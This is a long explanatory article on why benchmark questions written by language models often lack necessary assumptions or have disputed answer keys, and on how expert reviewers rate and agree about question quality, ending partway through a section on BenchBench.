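# Ambiguity and missing assumptions in benchmark questions written by language models, and how to measure question quality

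## What does a question need in order to have one correct answer?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to AI systems to measure and compare them. In many benchmarks, the tasks are exam questions, and a system's score is the share it answers correctly. The score is meaningful only if each question has one correct answer and the benchmark's makers have recorded it.

Test developers use the word item for a question together with what a grader needs to score it. The stem is the wording of the question, and the key is the answer that earns the point. A multiple-choice item also has a list of options, made up of the key and several distractors, which are meant to be wrong. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, defines such an item as a stem $q$, a set of choices $C$, a best answer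 $a$ in $C$, and distractors $D = C \setminus \{a\}$.

The correct answer to a multiple-choice question only has to be the best option, because distractors do not have to be false. NBME's *Item-Writing Guide* (2021), a manual from the National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States, describes a 32-year-old man whose limbs have grown weaker over four days, soon after a respiratory infection, and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The correct answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome. The other four options are possible, but experts would agree that they are less likely. So an item can have one correct answer in the sense that experts rank the same option first.

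Language models now write many benchmark questions, often from documents. A developer splits a research paper or textbook chapter into passages, gives the model one passage, and asks it to write a question that the passage answers, along with the correct answer and perhaps some wrong options. Other models or people then remove the questions that look bad. The test-taker gets the question without the passage.

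### One answer under every reasonable assumption

The answer to a question depends on definitions, conventions and everyday facts that the reader supplies. Let $B(q)$ be the set of background assumptions that a competent reader of question $q$ might adopt, and let $\mathrm{ans}(q,b)$ be the answer that follows from $q$ under assumption $b$. The question has one answer, or is determinate, if there is some answer $a$ such that $\mathrm{ans}(q,b)=a$ for every $b$ in $B(q)$. If $q$ is not determinate, a missing assumption is a statement $m$ that makes it determinate when added to it.

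The instruction "compute the covariance of (1,2,3,4) and (2,3,4,5)" has two defensible answers. Covariance measures how far two lists of numbers rise and fall together. The means are 2.5 and 3.5, and both lists have the same deviations from their mean, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying the deviations pair by pair and adding the products gives 5. A reader who treats the four pairs as the whole population divides by 4 and gets 1.25. A reader who treats them as a sample from a larger population divides by 3, the usual correction for estimating the means from the same data, and gets about 1.67. The missing assumption could be "use the population formula" or "use the sample formula". Adding either one would leave a single answer, but the two answers differ, so knowing that the question can be repaired is not enough to determine which answer its writer had in mind.

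The second example fails more completely: "A car accelerates uniformly from rest. How far does it travel?" Physics supplies the formula, distance $=\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, and then stops, because the question gives neither the acceleration $a$ nor the time $t$. At 2 metres per second squared the car covers 100 metres in 10 seconds and 400 metres in 20. No competent reader has a reason to prefer one pair of values, so there are no rival answers to choose between. There is no answer at all. (Both examples come from the instructions that Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, gave to models that had to flag ill-formed questions.)

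Problems that translate into equations or logic allow a stricter version of the same idea. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) treats such a problem as a set of variables, a set of constraints on them, some known values and a target. Suppose Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The target is $y = x_0 - x_1$, and the question gives $x_1 = 1$ but not $x_0$, so $y$ is unknown. A set of variables is called sufficient if knowing their values fixes the target, and here $x_0$ alone is sufficient. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to problems that lack several values at once, and counts a target as known only if every assignment still possible gives it the same value. This is the determinacy test with variable assignments in place of background assumptions. The degree of underspecification, $k$, is the size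 of the smallest sufficient set. It is 1 for Janet's eggs and 2 for the car, where the distance is still unknown if only the time is added.

In the formal version, the variables and constraints are fully listed, so a computer can check sufficiency. For a question in English, somebody has to decide what belongs in $B(q)$, and most of the disagreement about flawed questions is about that decision.

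### Five different flaws

A capable test-taker can lose a point unfairly for at least five reasons. It helps to distinguish them because they occur in different places and need different fixes.

The wording may be ambiguous. "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?" has one answer for the football team and another for the baseball team. Li and colleagues place this fault at the stage where a reader turns the sentence into a problem, because the words fit several problems, each of them solvable. Coding benchmarks, which use tests instead of an answer key, can also have ambiguous prompts. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of such benchmarks, describes a task about a monitoring program that declares a target down after a set number of failures and recovered after a set number of successes. The prompt allows two coherent readings of the program's behaviour. The auditors' method produced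 an extra test that accepts only the reading that the reference solution happens to follow. They use this test to show where the prompt needs clarifying, and do not penalise solutions that fail it.

A question can also have only one reading but lack information needed to answer it. The NBME guide gives a true-or-false statement that the incidence of cystic fibrosis is 1 in 2,000, and notes that experts would want to know whether this means the United States and whether it covers all ethnic groups. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of benchmarks that pair questions with pictures, gives the example "How big can this plant become?", which doesn't indicate whether to give height or diameter. There is no sharp line between missing information and ambiguous wording. One can describe the covariance question as having a word with two meanings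 or as lacking a convention, and the same added phrase fixes it either way.

Even when the stem is fine, two options may be defensible. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, has a logic item with $(F \wedge L) \wedge \neg C$ as the correct option and $F \wedge L \wedge \neg C$ as an incorrect one. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that the two formulas are equivalent. Balepur and colleagues found that some items in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor whose makers had a language model write extra distractors, also ended up with more than one correct option.

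Options can also hide a flaw in the stem. Suppose the covariance question came with the choices 1.25, 2.40, 3.10 and 4.75. A reader who computed 1.67 would see that it isn't listed, go back, and pick 1.25. The item then has one answer, even though the stem alone allows both values. NBME recommends covering the options and seeing whether the stem alone leads to the answer, which exposes this flaw.

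The answer key may be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, had an item on speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes the next piece of text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The item asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both parts. The original key was "less than 1", on the grounds that the hardware computes the two runs slightly differently. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit that sorts defects into 19 categories, changed it to exactly 1. The acceptance probability is the target's probability for the proposed text divided by the draft's, capped at 1, and for identical models that ratio is 1. The question concerns a property of the algorithm, so the defect is better classed as a wrong key than as a missing assumption, even though the question never specified exact arithmetic.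 The boundary between such categories is not always clear in real cases.

Finally, a grader may reject a correct answer even when the question and key are both sound. *TinyV* (2025) lists cases from mathematics in which rule-based grading software can do this. In one, the key is "f(x) = 2 x" and the model writes "f(x)=2x". In another, the only difference is a plus sign before an infinity symbol. Adding assumptions to the question would not fix these errors, because the fault is in the grading software.

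### How much may a question leave unsaid?

Every question leaves some assumptions unstated. For example, the derivative of sin *x* is cos *x* only if *x* is in radians, which few exams mention. Whether a question is determinate depends on how broadly we define $B(q)$, since no question is determinate if $B(q)$ contains every assumption anyone could imagine, and every question is if it contains only the assumptions the writer had in mind.

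Researchers found this problem in questions written by people well before models wrote benchmarks. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 questions that users had typed into Google. For each answer, the workers also edited the question as little as possible so that only that answer was correct. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers. One user asked when the first Harry Potter film came out. It premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November, so the workers recorded both dates and wrote an edited question for each. Many of these ambiguities became apparent only after someone had read the relevant pages. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) formally distinguishes ambiguity that is visible on the surface ("Who won?") from ambiguity that only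 a reader with the relevant knowledge can see.

The "more than half" figure depends on a generous $B(q)$. Most people who ask when a film came out want the date it opened in cinemas. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) leaves the AmbigQA data out of its main labelled set, partly because searching Wikipedia for all plausible answers gives a much finer-grained notion of ambiguity than the paper's own. The AmbigQA workers were also inconsistent about what they counted as ambiguous. The paper's title is a real search query and a better example of a flawed question, since it doesn't specify which championship, what "richest" means, or when. The answer key gives Manchester City. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which is hard to call a mistake because Leicester has played in the English division named the Championship.

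A looser standard works well enough in conversation. Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed*, call a question poorly posed only if an answerer who has thought about the asker's intent still cannot find a dominant interpretation. One of their examples, from an internet forum, is "Are chiropractors considered doctors?" Somebody replied about medical school and honorary titles, and the asker then explained that the question was about prescribing medicines. A benchmark doesn't allow this kind of clarification. The test-taker answers once, and the grader compares the answer with one key, so if the key follows a reading that 70% of experts prefer, the other 30% lose a point they may deserve.

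That argues for a rule close to the one in HLE-Verified, which requires a problem's assumptions to be either explicit or "standard within the domain". NBME's criterion is similar: whether a group of content experts would agree on the answer. Combining the two gives a usable test. It is fair to leave a convention unstated if practically all experts in the field would adopt it unprompted and would regard any other choice as an error. It is a flaw if two experts could choose differently and each defend the choice. A calculus exam can therefore ask for the derivative of sin *x* without specifying radians, because using degrees would be considered a mistake. The covariance question fails the test because statistics has two standard conventions and the question doesn't indicate which one applies. NBME gives the example of a flawed item that asks which signs are associated with ventricular septal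 defects, a kind of hole in the heart, in children. The answer depends on the child's age, the severity of the defect and whether it has been treated, and the guide notes that different assumptions lead to different answers "even among experts".

Whether a question has one correct answer can depend on who is taking the test. The covariance question is fair on the final exam of a course whose textbook divides by $n-1$, and a student who answers 1.25 has missed something the course taught. Gema and colleagues found a larger case in MMLU, where the law and accounting questions assume American rules without mentioning them. A candidate in an American bar exam knows which country's law applies, but a model that receives the same question in a benchmark has only the text. A lawyer trained in another country could give a different answer that is correct under their own country's law.

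A question for specialists can also look vague to an outsider who does not know what the field takes for granted, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that ordinary annotators can judge such questions reliably. Someone from the group the question is for should therefore judge whether it is flawed. *TestJack* relies on what solvers do instead of expert opinion. It counts a requirement as ambiguous if the prompt does not state it and most of the models that can pass the task skip it. This rule is easy to apply and its individual verdicts are hard to dispute, but if most of those models overlooked an unstated requirement that any engineer would consider obvious, the rule would still call it ambiguous.

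A generated question often has no specific intended test-taker. The developer may have asked for "graduate-level" questions without naming a country, a year or a textbook. In that case, only a reader who has the source passage is sure to share the assumptions behind the answer key, and the benchmark does not provide that passage.

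## Why do language models leave necessary assumptions out of the questions they write?

The most obvious reason is that the test-taker never sees the source passage. There are at least four other reasons, some supported by experiments and others mostly by common sense.

### The test-taker has no passage

People also write questions that depend on a passage. SQuAD is a reading-comprehension dataset for which people wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. One paragraph describes Super Bowl 50, the game that decided the 2015 season of American professional football, and one question about it is "What day was the game played on?" A reader who has the paragraph answers 7 February 2016. Anyone else would have to ask which game. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, wanted to use such questions in a test without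 passages, so they had a model rewrite them. The rewritten question names Super Bowl 50, the stadium and the city. (The first of these would have been enough.)

The original question was sound for SQuAD's readers because they had the paragraph it was written about. Without that paragraph, the question is flawed. A model writing for a benchmark has to write a question that makes sense without an accompanying paragraph.

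Without special instructions, models often fail to state the assumptions their questions depend on. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Design Good Questions Based on Context?*, report that when models are simply asked for questions about a passage, the questions often take the passage's narrow scope for granted and sometimes refer to the passage outright. They don't say how many did so. Using a stricter prompt, they then had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each write 1,024 questions from the same 256 Wikipedia passages, and had a model answer the questions with and without the passage. The answers were mostly satisfactory with the passage, but about a quarter of the questions got no proper answer without it. Some of those questions may have lacked context, while others were complete but asked about facts too obscure for the model to know, which is how the researchers explain the result.

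Questions written from a passage are often underspecified without it, but the passage can't be the whole explanation. For TriviaQA, another dataset, researchers collected questions that trivia enthusiasts had already written without a source passage, and only afterwards looked for documents containing the answers. Huang and colleagues, in the "richest club" paper, still found underspecified questions there, such as "Which month of the year came second in the Roman calendar?" This question leaves out the period. The answer is April for the oldest Roman calendar, which began in March, but February for the later calendar, which began in January.

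### The missing fact was in another part of the document

Splitting a document into passages can separate a result from the conditions behind it. Current models can read whole documents, but Majurski and Matuszek made each section a separate chunk to spread the questions across the text. They note that this relies on the document's author having chosen sensible sections.

Suppose page 3 of a hospital report states that the study followed Danish adults treated between 2015 and 2018, and page 9 states that 31% of patients relapsed within a year. A model that receives only page 9 can write "What share of patients relapse within a year?" with 31% as the correct answer. Nothing in its prompt shows that the question leaves out the country, age group and period.

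Developers can make this worse with a common instruction that forbids phrases such as "according to the text", since the test-taker has no text. Under this rule, "According to the report, what share of patients relapsed within a year?" becomes "What share of patients relapsed within a year?" The shorter question has the same gap but looks like a normal exam question, whereas any reviewer would throw out the original for citing a missing report.

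The prompt that Zhang, Liu and colleagues used contains the ban, but it also tells the model to "include all relevant context" and to name things directly instead of writing "it" or "the game". A model can always obey the ban. It can supply the context only if the chunk contains it or if the model remembers it from training, which is likely for a Super Bowl and unlikely for a hospital report. The researchers also attached section titles to each paragraph, which restores a little of what the splitting removed. (The prompt for PubHealthBench, a set of public-health questions, makes the model list the context a reader would need before it writes the question.)

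Some developers check for missing assumptions after the questions are written, but their checks target only part of the problem. *GRADE* (2025), a method for generating questions that combine several facts, shows a model only the question and its answer and has it reject the pair if it relies on missing context. The instructions focus on expressions with no clear referent, such as "he", "this technology" or "other countries". The relapse question contains no such expression and could easily pass. For *UNIDOC-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark for systems that search documents, human annotators read the question alone and judged whether it was self-contained, assuming that the answerer could search a large collection. A question about the benefits of solar energy listed in a particular 2022 government report therefore passes. That is reasonable for a search system, but a model answering without documents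 would need to have memorised the report.

When a chunk lacks a necessary fact, chunking is almost certainly why the question lacks it too, since a model cannot copy a fact it never received. How much chunking contributes overall is unknown, because none of these studies measured the flaw rate at different chunk sizes. Larger chunks wouldn't remove the problem, because a model can also leave out a condition that appears nearby in the text it receives. In the experiment by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o's questions drew on only about 27% of the sentences in a passage, even though the passages averaged fewer than six sentences.

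### The model settles on one reading

Whoever writes a question also writes its answer key, which requires choosing one interpretation of the question. A model that wrote the covariance question from the previous section might divide by 4 and record 1.25. If the same model later answers the question as a check, it may well divide by 4 again, and the matching answers would seem to confirm the key. Asking for a justification, as Majurski and Matuszek did to guard against wrong keys, would not necessarily help, because the working for 1.25 is correct if the reader accepts the population formula.

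The evidence for this comes from experiments in which models answered or judged questions rather than wrote them. QuestBench tests whether models can identify missing information. Li and colleagues removed one necessary value from each problem and had the model choose, from a list, the question that would recover it. The best models scored above 90% on school mathematics. OpenAI's o1-preview had the best score on logic puzzles, 50%, and a version of Gemini 2.0 had the best score on planning problems about rearranging stacked blocks, 47%. An ordinary search program that looked ten steps deep scored 99.8% on the logic puzzles and 93.9% on the planning problems.

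These tests ran from June 2024 to March 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The findings on how solving a problem compares with spotting what it lacks are more likely to still hold. When Li and colleagues kept only the problems that a model had solved with the missing value restored, its score at identifying what was missing rose somewhat in planning and hardly at all in logic. The filter removed almost no logic puzzles, however, because each has a true-or-false answer and a model needed to solve only one of possibly several restored versions. In another test, the models could answer "not sure" if a problem lacked information. That was the right answer to 41.8% of the planning problems, but three leading models gave it in 0.7% to 4.6% of cases when asked for a direct answer.

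Models flag ambiguity more often when asked directly whether a question is ambiguous than when asked to answer it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them labelled ambiguous, to ten models from the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 generation and their contemporaries. When asked directly, nine of the ten correctly flagged between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. When the same models had to answer the questions, none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones, and most did so on fewer than 1%.

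The results support a weaker claim than the title, which suggests that the models recognize the ambiguity but don't mention it. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions, but it also flagged 62% of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 70% and 68%, so it barely distinguished between the two. When explaining why a question was ambiguous, the models cited a name shared by several people or things more often than human annotators did, and they less often cited a missing scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" The hospital question is also missing a scope.

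Newer models still detect conflicting constraints far better than missing information, according to *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), which includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This makes sense, since the conflicting constraints are both in the prompt, while missing information is not.

Language models also accept conclusions that depend on unstated assumptions when they read contracts. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models decide whether a clause in a confidentiality agreement logically implied a given statement. In one example, the clause limits the use of information to the purpose for which it was disclosed, and the statement limits its use to the purposes named in the agreement. The statement follows only if the agreement names the purpose of the disclosure. With a simple prompt, the models wrongly accepted a statement that the clause left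 undetermined in 12% to 30% of all cases, depending on the model. They made the opposite error, calling an implied statement undetermined, in 1% to 10% of cases.

Some of these labels are open to dispute. For example, one clause covers all disclosed information, whatever its form, and the annotators ruled that this does not imply that confidential information may include speech. Many readers would say it does. The annotators agreed on only 81% of labels, mostly because they differed over whether a statement needed a further assumption. So part of the apparent model error comes from disagreement among people about how much a reader may assume.

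Recent models do not always commit to one reading of an ambiguous question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has more than one film version, and gave a long answer covering several possible intentions. In a test of AI search agents reported by The Decoder, agents that searched and then asked the user a question succeeded 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed immediately and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly and then guessed. Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) found in *LHAW* that frontier models differ widely in how well they recover from incomplete instructions when a simulated user is available, and that some ask too many questions.

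None of this helps much with writing an exam, which has one answer key and no user to ask. There is good evidence that models fill in missing assumptions without saying so when they answer questions. It is plausible that this tendency also makes them write incomplete questions and then miss the gaps when they check their own work, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Hard questions are worth more

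Benchmark developers want questions that strong models get wrong. Majurski and Matuszek, for instance, asked for "difficult" questions to probe an expert's knowledge. A model can make a question more difficult by requiring more knowledge or reasoning, or by leaving out a cue. Majurski and Matuszek point out that a needlessly opaque question is harder to answer but reveals little more about the answerer. These studies did not test whether models remove cues when a prompt demands difficulty, so this part of the explanation is only plausible.

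Selection is a different matter, because there the effect follows from arithmetic. Suppose a developer discards every question that a strong model answers correctly. Let $p$ be the share of flawed questions before this filter, $f$ the chance that the model misses a flawed question, and $s$ the chance that it misses a sound one. Among the questions that remain, the flawed share is

$$\frac{pf}{pf+(1-p)s}.$$

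The flawed share after filtering exceeds $p$ whenever $f$ is greater than $s$, that is, whenever the model misses flawed questions more often than sound ones. In Su and Cardie's data, GPT-4.1 missed 46.8% of the ambiguous questions and 31.3% of the unambiguous ones. At those rates, a flawed share of 5% would grow only to 7.3%. If a better model missed just 5% of the sound questions but still missed 46.8% of the ambiguous ones, the flawed share would grow from 5% to 33%. These numbers are illustrative, but in general, as models miss fewer sound questions, flawed ones make up more of what a difficulty filter keeps.

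Distractors can also turn out to be correct when a question leaves out an assumption. A good distractor is the result of a plausible mistake, so a model might offer 1.67 as a wrong option for the covariance question because students often divide by 3 instead of 4. But 1.67 is correct for a reader who uses the sample formula. A more convincing distractor is more likely to be correct under another reading of the question, unless someone checks it against each reading. Balepur and colleagues' finding that some MMLU-Pro items ended up with several correct options is consistent with this explanation, but it doesn't show that unstated assumptions were the reason.

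### The options carried part of the question

As with the covariance question, answer options can supply information that the stem leaves out. A football fan who saw the vague Super Bowl question with the four dates from Majurski and Matuszek's version, all in January or February 2016, could probably still work out which game it meant. Many developers now remove the options because models can exploit them, but this also removes the information that could clarify the question.

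In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) converted multiple-choice questions from Polish medical exams into open questions. They used text-matching rules to select questions that seemed answerable without the options. Medical experts then judged four models' answers. A senior physician later reviewed 74 cases in which one expert had disagreed with the unanimous verdict of seven AI judges, and dropped three because the official answer was out of date.

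In 20 of the remaining 71 cases, the model had answered a valid reading of the open question, but not the one the answer key assumed. The experts had accepted 19 of these 20 answers. The researchers found only one that might be a misunderstanding, and attributed most of the others to context lost with the options. Three of the questions asked for an incorrect statement. In the exam this meant picking the false one from a list, but without the list the models made up their own, which the wording allowed. In another 12 cases the model addressed the right issue in less detail than the key. Without the options, the question no longer showed how specific an answer should be.

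Twenty out of 71 is not a flaw rate, because the physician reviewed only disputed answers. Many of the cases also came from one expert whose judgments differed so much from the others' that the researchers excluded that person from their main analysis. Without this expert, the count is 7 of 43. The researchers also set aside 167 of the 1,200 annotations because the question was invalid, but that number includes outdated questions as well as unclear ones.

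This cause has the clearest demonstration of the five, because the same question exists in both forms and readers can see what the conversion removed. People wrote these questions and fixed rules converted them, so the study does not show how often the same thing happens to generated questions. But a developer who removes the options from generated questions runs the same risk.

### Models also fail to be ambiguous on purpose

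Language models sometimes fail to write ambiguous questions when asked to, which suggests that a general tendency towards vagueness doesn't explain why they leave out necessary assumptions. In *A Small Model Asks Better*, He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) needed ambiguous questions to train a system that asks users for clarification. They gave Mistral-Large-3 existing conversations and told it to add a final question that could refer to several things mentioned earlier. After a conversation about the Dadaists, it wrote "Did he have a significant impact on the movement?", which is ambiguous because "he" could be any of several artists. But after a reply about bots, it wrote "What are their capabilities?", where "their" obviously refers to the bots.

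The researchers say the model "frequently" produced questions of this resolvable kind. They don't give a failure rate, and it can't be calculated from the finished dataset's 821 questions that look ambiguous but are clear and 1,071 ambiguous ones, because people wrote part of the ambiguous set. The model underestimated what a reader could recover from the context, which is the opposite of the error a model makes when it writes "the game" for a reader who doesn't have the paragraph. Poor tracking of what the reader knows would explain both errors.

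Models also make errors in both directions when they judge such questions. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified 93% of the ambiguous questions but only 48% of the clear ones that looked ambiguous, while GPT-4o identified 48% and 92%. A small model trained on examples of both kinds got 85% and 87%. When He and colleagues retrained it without the clear questions that look ambiguous, its score on that group fell to 35%. This comparison shows that a lack of borderline examples in training caused the model to misjudge questions, but it doesn't show what causes models to write them badly.

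### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies has a model write questions from the same documents with only one cause removed. A developer could do this fairly simply by giving the model either a whole report or one section, and asking for either a difficult question or just a question. Experts would then count the missing assumptions without knowing which instructions produced each question.

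Su and Cardie come closest to testing whether a passage hides a question's gaps from a model that is reading it. They repeated their ambiguity test with Wikipedia passages in view. If passages hide gaps, models should recognise fewer ambiguous questions when they can see them. Six of the ten models did, and four recognised more. GPT-4o's recognition rate fell from 80% to 62%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 65% to 81%, and the average fell by about three percentage points. Eight of the ten also became more likely to call a clear question clear, so the passages seem to have made many of these models more likely to call a question unambiguous whether or not it was.

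This evidence only weakly supports the idea that seeing the passage causes the flaw. The models were judging questions they had not written, and the passages came from a search on each question, so the passages could describe several possible answers. A model that writes a benchmark question usually sees a single passage with a single answer, which gives it even less evidence that another answer exists.

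## How do experts rate generated questions, and how far do they agree?

Readers need to know the field to tell whether a question is missing an assumption. PubHealthBench tests language models on British public-health guidance. It is a useful example because its developers at the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) describe each step from the source documents to the reviewers' verdicts.

### From guidance documents to questions

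Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy LLMs?*, split 1,150 guidance documents from the government's website into 20,488 chunks at section headings. They attached the higher-level headings to each chunk to keep some of the wider context. They used a language model to pick out the chunks that contained a public-health recommendation and also dropped very long chunks, which left 7,946.

Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, then wrote two questions about each chunk. Its input also included the chunks on either side. Each question had one correct option and six distractors. Before writing a question, the model had to list the context the question would need, such as the disease, sub-population, geographical area and time period. This produced 15,666 correctly formatted candidate questions.

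An older Llama model removed the questions it classified as faulty, which left 14,440. The researchers then took out questions about withdrawn guidance, balanced the number of questions from web pages and PDFs, and kept about 4,000 in reserve. The published benchmark has 8,090 questions from 687 documents.

When a model takes the multiple-choice test, each question comes with a note that it relates to UKHSA guidance available on the government website on 8 January 2025. The note gives the authority and the date, and mostly makes the country clear. MMLU's law questions have no such note, though they assume American rules without mentioning them. The UKHSA note doesn't specify a disease or age group, so those still have to be in the question.

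### What counted as a flaw

The researchers used two different sets of labels, and the best-known figures from the study come from different sets.

In an early check, two experts labelled 150 questions from the first version of the pipeline. They used five labels adapted from the audit of MMLU by Gema and colleagues: valid, ambiguous question, ambiguous options, incorrect answer, and multiple correct answers. "Ambiguous question" covered any question "missing context necessary to answer the question", such as the disease or the population, as well as questions that made no sense or had serious grammatical errors. The experts agreed on 81% of the questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, and then settled the rest with a third expert.

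The experts agreed on 81% of the 150 questions and disagreed on about 28. After the discussion, they considered about 16% flawed, or about 24 questions, which is fewer than they had initially disagreed on. Harris and colleagues report that even experts found it hard to decide how much ambiguity a valid question may contain. This is the problem of how broadly to define $B(q)$, the set of assumptions a competent reader might adopt.

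Each question received only one label, which hides some of the missing assumptions. Suppose the guidance recommends one dose of a vaccine for adults and two for infants, and a question asks how many doses people should have, with both numbers among the options. One expert could call the question ambiguous because it doesn't specify the population, while another could say it has two correct answers. They would be counted as disagreeing even though they had found the same fault.

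For the final check, reviewers graded a random sample of 800 questions from the finished benchmark as good, acceptable or invalid. The reviewers were agency employees with experience in data science or public health. Pairs graded 150 questions and discussed their differences, then single reviewers graded the other 650. They found about 5.5% of the questions invalid (95% confidence interval 4.1% to 7.3%). In most of these, a distractor was as good an answer as the key.

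Under the final instructions, an acceptable question "may be missing some context" as long as it can still be answered, and acceptable questions count as valid. A reviewer could therefore notice a missing assumption and still pass the question, so the 5.5% is not the share of questions that have one. The standard also changed along with the questions, so the drop from 16% to 5.5% overstates or understates the improvement by an unknown amount. The questions almost certainly improved, since the researchers had rewritten the prompt and switched to a better model.

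Other researchers may overstate the extent of this review. Experts reviewed about a tenth of PubHealthBench's questions, but *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes PubHealthBench, describes the questions as "later reviewed by human experts".

### How high could a perfect model score?

Harris and colleagues estimate that a model with perfect knowledge of the guidance would score about 97%. If 5.5% of the questions are invalid and most of those have two equally good options, the model has to guess between the two and gets half of them right. That gives

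$$94.5\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 5.5\% \approx 97\%.$$

To check this, they looked at how 24 models did on the invalid questions in the reviewed test set. The average score was about 60%. Guessing among seven options would give about 14%, so the result fits the idea that the models had usually narrowed the choice to two. Scores ranged from 26% for the smallest model to 79% for GPT-4.1, but the sample was small. The published percentages are all consistent with 42 invalid questions, which would make each answer worth more than two percentage points. Llama 3.3, which wrote the questions, scored 62%, about the same as many others, so there is no sign that it recognised the answers it had marked as correct.

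The 97% is an expected score, not a strict limit. A model that guesses the keyed answer on 79% of invalid questions could reach almost 99%. The true ceiling could also be lower than 97%, since some acceptable questions lack context and a perfectly informed model might interpret them differently and not match the key.

The researchers also gave the models the reviewed questions without the options, and had another model compare the answers with the guidance. The best score fell from about 93% to 74%, and one mid-sized model, Phi-4, dropped from 87% to 39%. Harris and colleagues explain that models had to recall the guidance without hints, could no longer eliminate wrong options, and sometimes added claims that the guidance doesn't contain. Some of the drop may also be due to missing information in the questions, because the reviewers had approved them with the options attached, and options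 can carry information that the stem leaves out, as the Polish medical exams showed.

### The filter discarded many sound questions

Losing good questions matters little when a developer can easily generate more, so Harris and colleagues wanted a filter with high recall (one that catches most of the flawed questions), even if its precision was low and it also rejected many sound ones.

They tested the filter on the early questions that the experts had labelled. It would have reduced the flaw rate from about 16% to about 8%, and it flagged 44% of the questions. Recall and precision follow from these figures. Out of 100 questions, 16 are flawed. The filter flags 44 and passes 56, and 8% of those 56, or about 4.5, are flawed. So it catches about 11.5 of the 16:

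$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{11.5}{16} \approx 72\%, \qquad \text{precision} \approx \frac{11.5}{44} \approx 26\%.$$

The filter would also reject about 32 of the 84 sound questions, or 39% of them.

These two results are calculated from rounded percentages and are not stated in the paper. If the test used all 150 labelled questions, the best-fitting whole numbers are 24 flawed questions and 66 flagged ones, with 17 in both groups, which gives a recall of 71% and a precision of 26%. The paper's confusion matrix, which compares the filter's results with the experts' labels, is more reliable than these estimates. Either way, two dozen flawed questions are too few to measure recall well, and a filter that misses more than a quarter of the flaws has high recall only in a weak sense.

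It probably did worse on the final questions. It removed 1,226 of the 15,666 candidates, or about 8%. If 5.5% of the 14,440 survivors were invalid, then about 790 invalid questions got through. Even if every one of the 1,226 rejected questions was truly flawed, recall would be 1,226 out of about 2,020, or 61%. If precision was still 26%, the filter caught only about 320 flawed questions and its recall was below 30%. (This assumes that the flaw rate among the 8,090 published questions also holds for the rest of the survivors.)

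One plausible reason is that the better generator made fewer obvious mistakes. A question that doesn't name the disease is easier to spot than a distractor that is as good as the key, and by the end most of the remaining flaws were distractors of this kind. Harris and colleagues considered the filter less important in the final version because the new prompt and model had already removed so many bad questions.

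### What is 81% agreement worth?

Two people can agree often without having much skill. If both call nearly every question valid, they will agree on nearly every question, even if they pick the few exceptions by rolling dice. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the raters agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each rater assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they usually do. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

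For the early PubHealthBench questions, $p_o$ is 0.81 and kappa is 0.39. Solving the formula for the missing quantity gives

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.81 - 0.39}{1 - 0.39} \approx 0.69.$$

If two raters each called a random 83% of the questions valid, they would agree on about 69% of the questions by chance (0.83 × 0.83). The experts agreed on 81%, which is 12 percentage points above chance out of a possible 31. Their agreement after correcting for chance is therefore 0.39 (12 / 31).

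Neither high raw agreement nor a high kappa implies the other. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) had two people label 60 Korean exam questions on a four-level scale by how much the solver must work out how a rule applies. The two chose the same level only 57% of the time, but their kappa was 0.60. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which would have been low here because the researchers had picked questions spread evenly over the levels. They also used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for neighbouring levels.

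### Rare flaws make agreement look worse

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap between the two measures. To compare language models as benchmark writers, the study had them write 16,669 questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, working from summaries of each subject instead of source passages. Two raters marked whether each question in a sample of 150, 25 from each of six models, had a fatal flaw. Both raters gave complete labels for 146 questions.

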